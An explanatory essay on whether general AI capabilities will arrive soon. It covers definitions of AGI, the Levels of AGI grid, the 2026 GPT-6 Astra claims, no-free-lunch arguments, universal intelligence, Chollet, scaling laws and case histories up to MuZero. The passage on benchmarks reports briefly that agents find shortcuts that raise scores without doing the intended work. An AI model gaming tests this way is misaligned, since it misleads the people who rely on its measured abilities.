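# From narrow to general AI: the evidence on whether broad capabilities arrive in the near term

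## What narrow and general mean, and what is being forecast

Narrow AI, also called specialised AI, does one task or one family of tasks, such as playing chess or transcribing speech. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most or all cognitive tasks, meaning tasks that need thinking rather than physical work. General-purpose AI falls between the two. It is a single system that people can use for many kinds of task, however well it does each one. Researchers have pursued both narrow and general AI since the field began in the 1950s. The argument over whether broad abilities will arrive within about ten years is separate and more recent, and much of it depends on which kind of AI a forecaster means.

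AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, is the standard example of a narrow system. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five, but it could do nothing except play Go. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, a chapter of a 2021 Stanford report, points out that AlphaGo was narrow even though the method that produced it was general. A general method can keep producing narrow systems indefinitely.

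The same chapter classed every leading AI application of 2021 as narrow, which is now out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and in the launch video the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court, as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A company's own video is poor evidence of how reliably a system does these tasks, but it is good enough evidence that the tasks are of different kinds, which is all "general-purpose" requires.

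### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology. He meant "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Few people noticed the phrase, and it spread after others coined it independently a few years later. Ben Goertzel describes this second coinage in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on human-level AI, found their working title "Real AI" too provocative, and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to about 2002, though other accounts give 2001.

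The editors had rejected the phrase "strong AI", partly because it implied that other AI work was "weak", and partly because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a claim about whether computers have minds. Goertzel also had reservations about the new phrase, admitting that "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general". On that view, generality comes in degrees, so it is slightly odd to ask for a yes-or-no answer about whether a system has it.

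The meaning has since drifted. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026) that many people have come to take "general" to mean "superhuman". These are different properties. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else, whereas the first large language models (systems that produce text by predicting the next word) could barely form a coherent sentence but would respond on almost any subject.

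### Breadth and performance

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper co-authored by Legg, is the best-known attempt to keep the two properties apart. It reviews nine existing definitions, then replaces the single threshold with a grid. The rows measure performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, and the columns measure generality, or the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level. The examples below come from the paper, and its ratings of general systems date from September 2023.

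| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | Human workers hired through a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
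| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold | None |

In the table, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is rated Exceptional, and the modern chess engine Stockfish is rated Superhuman. Over twenty-five years, chess programs moved down one row, to a higher performance level, but stayed in the narrow column.

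A chatbot is harder to classify. A general system earns the level it reaches on *most* tasks, so one that excels at some tasks can still have a low rating. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated it "Emerging AGI" overall. The mathematics rating is long out of date. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A current chatbot is plainly a general system, and on many tasks it performs well above the Emerging level.

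It is much less clear which row it has reached overall, because benchmark scores don't show how a system ranks among skilled adults. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, argues that existing tests don't cover the full range of human cognition or provide robust comparisons with human performance.

The grid also leaves unclear how many tasks a system must do well to reach a given level. Suppose a system attempts a hundred cognitive tasks. On 40 it beats 90% of skilled adults, on 30 it lands around the 60th percentile, and on the last 30 it does no better than an unskilled person. (Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness.) Its breadth is then 100 tasks at the Emerging threshold, 70 at Competent and 40 at Expert. It is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but not if it means nine tenths. Morris and colleagues do not specify the proportion, though they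 expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, and they do not list the tasks. They also write that a tester can rule a system out at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, which is hard to reconcile with tolerating some failures. A later critique, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), credits the grid for making generality explicit but finds the link between percentiles and levels underspecified, and notes that there is no set procedure for revising the levels.

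The grid is therefore useful for describing AI systems but poor at measuring them. It does show that breadth and performance are only partly separate. When a system improves at tasks it already does badly, more of them reach the Competent level, so its measured breadth at that level grows even though it hasn't learned to do any new kind of task.

### What "broad capabilities" includes

The term "broad capabilities" covers at least three different abilities, which forecasters often treat as the same thing. Evidence for one can be very weak evidence for another.

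The simplest kind of generality is wide knowledge. A model that has processed a large share of the written record can answer questions on tax law and on beetles, and exams measure this fairly well. The next kind is skill across many kinds of task, such as drafting a tax return, identifying a beetle from a photograph, or writing a program to catalogue beetles. People often know about a task without being able to do it, or the reverse, so there is no reason to assume that the two go together in machines.

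The remaining ability is coping with unfamiliar or uncertain situations. AI100 describes part of it as adapting knowledge from one task to new situations with little or no extra training. Morris and colleagues add metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask a person for help. They argue that generality requires these abilities because no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance. The researcher François Chollet defines intelligence itself as the efficient acquisition of new skills.

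People who agree about what current systems can do still disagree sharply here. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need the entire internet, and would learn much better than people do from much less reading. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether AGI requires a model that keeps learning after its training ends. Brockman replied that it makes little difference whether a system stores new lessons in its parameters or in a written scratchpad, so long as it behaves like something that can learn and adapt. Bach is judging how efficiently a system learns and Brockman whether it ends up useful, so a system could do well by one standard and badly by the other.

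### Three claims of rising strength

With breadth and performance separated, the forecast that "general AI" will arrive splits into three:

1. **Breadth.** One system does many kinds of cognitive task.
2. **Parity.** One system matches most people at most cognitive tasks.
3. **Superiority.** One system outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Each of these claims has been used as a definition of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGI because they could do so many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. This is the breadth claim, which corresponds to "Emerging AGI" on the grid. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires parity, meaning an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*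 (2025) collects sample definitions, including a stricter one that requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at all human cognitive skills.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which falls somewhere between parity and superiority. Morris and colleagues place this definition at their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile, though the charter does not specify which humans the systems must outperform.

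The meaning of parity also depends on which people a system is compared with. Most people cannot translate Finnish or read a chest X-ray, so a system that does either badly already matches most people. The grid avoids this problem by comparing systems only with adults who have the relevant skill. Its "Competent AGI" is therefore much more demanding than parity with the general public, and a forecaster who switches between the two comparisons can shift an arrival date by years without changing any belief about the technology.

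The claims are nested. A system that outperforms experts at nearly everything also matches most people at most things, and a system that does that can obviously do many kinds of task. For any given year, then:

P(superiority) ≤ P(parity) ≤ P(breadth)

A forecaster can consistently put breadth at 100% by 2036, since it is already here, parity at 50% and superiority at 5%. Another can put them at 100%, 95% and 80%. The two disagree widely about the next decade, yet both will answer "yes" if a survey asks whether AI systems will have broad capabilities by then. Goertzel, for example, grants breadth but not parity or superiority. After using GPT-6 Astra, Goertzel told Musser that it only does faster what Goertzel could do alone, and that it lacks a creative spark.

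None of the three claims is about robots or deployment. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their requirements, and they count what a system could do even if nobody has deployed it. Forecasts of economic upheaval need further premises. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists some of them: to transform a society, a technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to complementary inventions.

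### How developers make and test current models

Developers build a model like GPT-6 Astra in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in enormous quantities of text. In AI100's example, a model given "I really enjoyed reading your..." should assign a high probability to "book" and a low one to "bicycle". No human has to label the data, because the correct word is already in the text. Predicting it well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. AlphaGo was rewarded only for winning the game, while a language model might be rewarded for writing a program that passes its tests.

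Many systems now work as agents, meaning they take a series of actions towards a goal, use tools such as a web browser, and react to what happens. The term's definition is nearly as unsettled as that of AGI. Lassiter and Bent (2026) find in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers apply it to anything from a program that calls one tool to a system that pursues a long objective without help. A harness is the software around the model that passes it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

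A model's harness can greatly affect its performance. The nonprofit ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out the goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. The same model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A harness can also hurt performance. Brockman told Stratechery that written guidance OpenAI's staff had built up for earlier models now makes Astra perform worse.

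ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks allow comparison between systems, but agents often find shortcuts that raise the score without doing the intended work. Lassiter and Bent report that evaluations seldom detect these shortcuts.

### The declarations of September 2026

Brockman closed the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared the remark with the charter's definition, which Brockman did not do. According to a report from the briefing quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term no longer has the contractual force it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI has not officially called the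 model AGI, though Brockman's personal view is that "we're there", as Horne reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The prediction in the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, was even looser, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). He did not define the term. It was his second such announcement of the year, after one in March. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) covers both and also describes an earnings call at which Huang dismissed the milestone as senseless and said that AGI had already arrived "for certain tasks", in TechSpot's paraphrase. AI limited to certain tasks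 is narrow under all the definitions above. Huang also has a stake in the claim, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester reports in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, checked both statements and found that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman and Huang were right if they meant breadth, though Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made that case about three years earlier. To show that GPT-6 Astra met the charter's standard, they needed to compare it with human workers across most of the economy, and neither of them did.

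## Theoretical arguments for and against a path from narrow to general ability

A single AI system can already do many kinds of cognitive task, so the theoretical dispute is about what comes next. Some researchers think that true generality is impossible in principle. Others think it is possible but doubt that more training data will produce it. The technology researcher Eric Drexler has argued that general capability does not require a single general system. None of these arguments implies a specific date, but they imply different weaknesses in current systems.

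### No free lunch

The case for impossibility usually starts from a theorem. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) considers programs that search for the best of many options, such as the shortest route through a set of cities, and proves that any two of them perform equally well on average across all possible problems. A program that beats random guessing on some problems must therefore do worse than it on others.

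David Wolpert proved a similar result for programs that learn from examples. It holds because the set of all possible problems includes every way of breaking a pattern as well as every way of continuing it. Suppose a program is given examples in which inputs 1, 2 and 3 all produce the output 0, and it must predict whether input 4 produces 0 or 1. If both possibilities count equally, a program that continues the pattern is right half the time, and so is one that always predicts a break in the pattern.

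Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, relies on these theorems in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) to conclude that "there can never be a completely general intelligence". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, uses them to reject any definition of AGI that covers every computable task.

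But almost all possible problems are noise. At most one in 512 random strings of bits can be compressed by ten bits or more, whereas real data compress very well. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that this shared structure lets one learner work in many fields. They rearranged tables of data, such as records of advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The images had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned enough for the researchers to prove meaningful limits on their error rates on new data. The researchers also found that GPT-3, an early large language model, strongly favours simple number sequences over complicated ones, and that even untrained language models have this bias.

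Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that all programs perform equally well on average exactly when every problem in the set is equally likely and shuffling any problem's answers always produces another problem in the set. They find that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to meet these conditions.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers part of this well. He argues that showing some problems are more likely than others in the real world doesn't tell anyone which program to use, because someone still has to assume that a given program suits the problems at hand. He never claimed that all problems are equally likely there. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), a philosophical analysis, argues that any assumption about how likely different problems are needs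 a justification, including the assumption that they are equally likely.

This leaves the puzzle of why learning from experience works, but it is not an objection to AGI in particular. The same theorems apply to human brains, so if they ruled out a machine that matches people across cognitive work, they would also rule out human ability at that work.

LeCun accepts this and concludes that people aren't general either. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that brains and large AI models could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough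 of any of these, and so handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides can be right, and neither point affects parity, which uses human ability as the standard, however specialised that ability is.

The same paper makes a better argument that doesn't depend on the theorems. A system with a fixed amount of energy and computing power can use it all on one task or divide it among many, so a specialist should outperform a generalist with the same resources. Training on several tasks can also make a model worse at each of them when the tasks compete for the same parameters. The paper uses AlphaFold as its example and argues that folding proteins and folding laundry should be left to separate AI systems.

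This implies that specialist systems will remain the best in their own fields, which is plausible for protein folding, but not that general ones will fall short of people. Budgets are also rarely equal, since developers can spread the cost of a general model over far more customers. As the paper concedes, training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

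Even if nothing is perfectly general, some systems are more general than others. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned that idea into a formula. They began from an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

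- **π** is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
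- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **Υ(π)**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) sets how much each environment counts. Every extra bit of description halves the weight, because a bit has two possible values. Suppose only three environments existed, and that a chess machine and a simple all-round learner earned these rewards:

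| Environment | K(μ) | Weight | Chess machine | Simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Simple game | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The chess machine scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The learner scores 0.5/8 + 0.5/32, or about 0.078, which is 80 times as much, even though it does no task perfectly. A real description of chess would need far more than ten bits, so the real gap would be much wider. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a simple agent that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded.

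They justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits those numbers equally well and gives 58 as the next one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weights.

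Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment would require running all the shorter programs and checking their output. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. The set of environments, E, is also infinite.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, got around this by sampling. They generated random programs in a language with only eight symbols, treated each program as an environment, and threw out any that took more than 1,000 computing steps to respond to an action. An agent's score was its average reward over the rest.

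Their work also exposed the measure's main weakness, which is that the scores depend on the choice of programming language, because the length of a program varies between languages. A very simple language favours small logical and mathematical puzzles. Legg and Veness suggest that a language built to resemble the real world would give more realistic weights, but its designer would have to decide what the real world is like. As in Wolpert's problem, someone must choose which problems matter.

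A high score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does not amount to AGI as most people use the term. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning programs, because so much of the brain is devoted to processing signals from the human senses. Being good at tax law adds almost nothing to the score, because tax law takes a very long program to describe. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI, cannot be computed. The theory makes sense of the idea that generality comes in degrees, but it offers little help in building a general system or predicting when one will arrive.

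### Chollet's objection to bought skill

Universal intelligence mostly measures performance, which Chollet, then at Google, thinks is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a known task, either by building in human knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by adding training data.

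In his extreme case, a program stores a huge table of situations with the right action for each. When it meets a new situation, it looks up the most similar one. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game without learning anything useful elsewhere. Skill at a task that the developers knew about in advance therefore does not prove intelligence.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so a fair comparison between systems has to account for what was built into each one, how much experience it had, and how far the test differs from that experience. Two programs might start with the same relevant knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. Chollet would call the first far more intelligent, even though both now play equally well.

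He cites OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, as a warning. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but in a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

If Chollet is right, a system that gained broad skills from vast training data should fail in situations that differ much from that data. In 2019 he thought this was true of deep learning generally, and cited a finding that 30 million training situations were too few to teach a network to drive by imitation. He allowed that later methods might generalise better, but wanted this shown with tests that control for preparation. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to a puzzle set in Chollet's paper, make his 2019 view hard to defend for current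 models, though a score alone doesn't measure how efficiently a system learned.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. This objection applies more to the test than to the idea behind it.

A more serious reply is that employers don't care how a system acquired its skills. Chollet partly agrees, writing that skill is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. His argument is therefore strongest for work that developers cannot anticipate. If most paid work is foreseeable, skill gained from training data or built-in knowledge could be enough for much of it.

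Chollet also agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is limited in scope. People are very good at finding the shortest route between a few points on a map, for example, but bad at finding the longest. He therefore argues for measuring AI over the range of tasks that people can handle. Goldfeder and colleagues adopt a similar standard, speed of learning, but don't use humans as the reference point.

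### Learning many skills by predicting text

The main argument that broad training leads to general ability concerns prediction. It runs roughly like this:

1. People use many skills to write text, including arithmetic, law and guessing what others are thinking.
2. A model that uses those skills can predict the text better than one that relies on surface patterns.
3. Training changes the model in whatever way improves its predictions.
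4. So, with enough varied text and a large enough model, training will produce many of those skills.

To predict what follows "17 × 24 =" reliably, for instance, a model must either have memorised the answer or be able to multiply. There are too many multiplication problems to memorise, so at some point learning to multiply becomes easier. The simplicity bias that Goldblum and colleagues found supports this step, since a short rule is simpler than a long list of cases.

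LeCun held a version of this hope himself. In *Learning Abstractions*, he recalls working for at least ten years on prediction from video, expecting that a system trained this way would come to understand how the world works. He was surprised that simple prediction worked so well for text. The Decoder reports that Adam Brown of Google DeepMind disagrees with LeCun, arguing that understanding can emerge from next-word prediction at a sufficient scale.

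Researchers measure prediction by a model's loss. Whenever the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula, or scaling law, for the average loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, because nobody can predict text perfectly. This E is unrelated to the E in Legg and Hutter's formula. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from experiments. The original estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Other researchers have since revised them, but the shape of the curve matters more here than the exact values.

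For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Making both the model and the data ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computing and lowers the loss to about 1.81. Progress is therefore predictable, but each further reduction in loss takes much more computing than the one before.

The weakest part of the argument is that the formula has no term for any particular ability. Loss is an average over all text, most of which has nothing to do with any given skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's loss on these tokens falls from 5 (hopeless) to 0.1 (nearly perfect). Its average loss falls by only about 0.0005, less than half a percent of the improvement in the example above, so a model could learn arithmetic, or fail to, with hardly any visible effect on the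 loss curve.

So a forecaster can predict the next model's loss quite well without knowing what the model will be able to do. The argument supports expecting *some* new skills with each large drop in loss, but these may not be the skills needed for parity, especially if the needed skills leave few traces in text.

### Drexler's comprehensive services

Everything so far rests on the assumption that a general system would be one model or agent. Drexler (2019) questions this in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He thinks researchers took the assumption from an idealised picture of a human decision-maker, and that AI development looks quite different.

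His alternative is "comprehensive AI services". LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A system that translates a document would qualify, but an agent with an open-ended goal, such as running a company indefinitely, would not.

Developers automate one task after another, including AI research itself. Once services can design, train and test new services, the collection can respond to a new demand by producing another specialist. It might eventually cover every task people want done, although no component could do more than a few of them. In a talk at EA Global (2018), a conference on effective altruism, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" corresponds to "general" in AGI. He said agents would be useful products of such a system but not its centre.

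This is a good answer to the view that narrow AI must stay narrow in its effects. It also fits Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialists, which they would combine into larger systems with carefully engineered coordination.

Coordination is the difficult part, though. A person or program has to divide an unfamiliar problem into pieces, choose a service for each, and notice when the results don't fit together. If people do this, they still supply much of the general ability. If software does it, it needs a broad understanding of what all the services do, and begins to look like the general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

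So far, developers have built broad language models first and then turned them into services by adding instructions and tools. A company that wants a contract checker and a travel planner can use the same model for both. Drexler was right that useful AI would often take the form of bounded services, but the models behind those services have not needed to be as specialised as he suggested.

### World models and lasting learning

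Critics of language models accept that the models are broad but doubt that they can become much more than that. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun lists three limitations.

One argument is that the physical world contains too much unpredictable detail. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun wants systems to predict an abstract summary instead, as physicists predict the pressure of a gas while ignoring individual molecules.

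He also thinks that language models lack a proper world model, by which he means something that predicts how a possible action would change the current state of the world. A system with a world model could compare plans before acting, even in unfamiliar situations. He expects language models to fail on unusual questions, sometimes absurdly, because experts cannot write training examples for every question.

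Gary Marcus has for years made a similar objection, that a language model keeps no explicit, up-to-date record of the situation it is dealing with. Chatbots that could recite the rules of chess have made illegal moves in the middle of a game, which suggests that they were not keeping track of the board.

Experiments on small models show that learning to predict can produce a world model, but it can also produce shortcuts that work nearly as well and may fail when the task changes. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported training a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They could still read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered those internal positions, its predicted moves changed accordingly. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported on a model that predicted planetary orbits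 accurately, but when they trained it further to calculate the forces involved, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

LeCun also argues that small errors accumulate, a point Goldfeder and colleagues repeat. If each step of a task has a 1% chance of going wrong and nothing can be corrected, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. This result depends mostly on the assumption that nothing can be corrected, but an agent that runs its own code and sees an error message can try again. Even without correction, reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance of success to about 37%, so a modest gain in reliability can look like a sudden new ability.

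LeCun concedes that systems which generate many candidate answers and select the best are doing a primitive kind of search, and that computers can check programs and mathematical proofs automatically. He doesn't regard such systems as pure language models. That may be fair, but it limits his objection to pure language models, which leading developers have already moved beyond.

A harder objection to dismiss is that a standard language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so it doesn't improve with experience on the job as a new employee would. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says reasoning keeps becoming more general but the ability to learn from experience is still missing. Brockman's reply, that written notes can do the same job as changed parameters, works for facts and instructions but is less convincing for skills that people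 find hard to put into words.

The critics include people with commercial reasons to be optimistic. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and both he and LeCun argued that large language models were not a path to it. LeCun, however, has an interest in this skepticism, since he now chairs AMI Labs, a company named after the "advanced machine intelligence" he hopes to see instead.

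### Three routes to broader ability

These arguments leave three ways in which AI could continue to broaden, and they do not all lead to AGI.

A single broad learner would pick up unfamiliar tasks about as efficiently as people do and retain what it learned. If it also performed as well as people across cognitive work, it would meet even Chollet's standard, so building one is the clearest path to AGI. The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule this out. Researchers still disagree about whether larger language models can become such a learner or whether it will take something like LeCun's world models.

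Many narrow parts combined could also qualify as AGI if they work as one system. Morris and colleagues' grid rates a system by what it can do, regardless of its components, so specialist models that work together seamlessly could reach the same level as a single model. A catalogue of services that people must choose and connect would not be AGI, no matter how much of the economy it automated.

Chollet and LeCun would describe most language models so far as broad but inefficient learners. Developers keep adding skills through more data and training, but the models remain poor at acquiring skills on their own. Adding skills this way could meet the standard in OpenAI's charter if most economically valuable work is predictable enough to train for in advance. It would not meet Chollet's standard or that of Morris and colleagues, who expect a general system to be able to learn new skills.

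## Case histories of specialised and general systems

Researchers have often built both a specialised system and a more general one for the same task, and comparing the two provides a rough test of these theories. Until about 2020, the specialised system nearly always performed better. General systems have since caught up in several fields, most clearly in mathematics, but not in all of them.

### The General Problem Solver and expert systems

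In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, the best-known early attempt at a general system. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958), an early account of it, describes a simple method. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an action that reduces it. If something blocks that action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal.

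In Newell and Simon's illustration, a parent has to get a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car's battery is dead, so the parent now needs a new one, and so on until the parent reaches a step they can take.

The General Problem Solver solved quite a few logic problems in the original paper, according to Middlesex University's lecture notes of the same name. By 1969 Newell and George Ernst had applied the program to eleven kinds of problem, including symbolic integration and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. But only the search procedure was general. For each new kind of problem, a person had to write out the objects, the permitted actions, and a table showing which actions reduce which differences, and this was often the hard part. Larger problems also overwhelmed the search, since ten possible actions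 at each step give ten billion different sequences of ten steps.

Expert systems replaced the earlier approach in practical use because they relied on specialists' knowledge. Engineers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into hundreds of if-then rules. *From So Simple a Beginning* (Shadbolt, 2022) gives the example of a rule that if a patient's white blood cell count is below 2,500, then the count is low. The program chains such rules together until it reaches a diagnosis.

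MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, shows how well a specialised system could work in medicine, where the General Problem Solver had no comparable use. In a 1979 trial, eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis cases without knowing who or what had proposed them. They approved 65% of MYCIN's recommendations, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for members of Stanford's medical faculty.

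Expert systems sold well in the 1980s and early 1990s, in fields from medicine to aerospace. Shadbolt attributes their decline to inflated expectations and the difficulty of maintaining large collections of rules. MYCIN's developers removed its medical rules and reused the remaining software for other subjects, such as lung disease, but someone still had to write a new set of rules for each one. Newell, meanwhile, kept working towards a general system. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces his work from the General Problem Solver to Soar, a program meant to embody a single theory of human thought.

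### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The best game-playing programs of the next two decades were specialised too. Shadbolt points out that IBM could not easily transfer Deep Blue's chess ability to other tasks. IBM's Watson looked more promising because it answered questions on almost any subject to win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but its skill was at quizzes. IBM then tried to turn it into a physician and ended up with assistants for routine tasks.

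DeepMind took a different approach with AlphaGo and its successors. Each new program needed less built-in knowledge about its game than the one before.

| Program | What DeepMind supplied | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Rules and records of human games | Go | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Rules | Go | Beat the 2016 AlphaGo 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Rules | Go, chess, shogi | Beat the chess engine Stockfish, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws |
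| MuZero (2019) | Legal moves in the current position, and the score | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari video games | Roughly matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a record average score on Atari |

AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish was a success for a general method. Programmers had refined chess engines by hand for decades, but AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours of playing against itself on some 5,000 specialised chips. MuZero went further by learning to predict the consequences of its moves, a limited version of the world model that LeCun wants.

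None of these programs was a general agent, though. DeepMind trained a new network for every game, so the copy of AlphaZero that beat Stockfish could not play Go, and MuZero needed 60 separate systems to master 60 games. The series shows that one learning method can replace many kinds of human expertise. It is weak evidence that a single system can hold many skills at once, because DeepMind never trained any of these systems to do that.

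### GPT-3 and Gato

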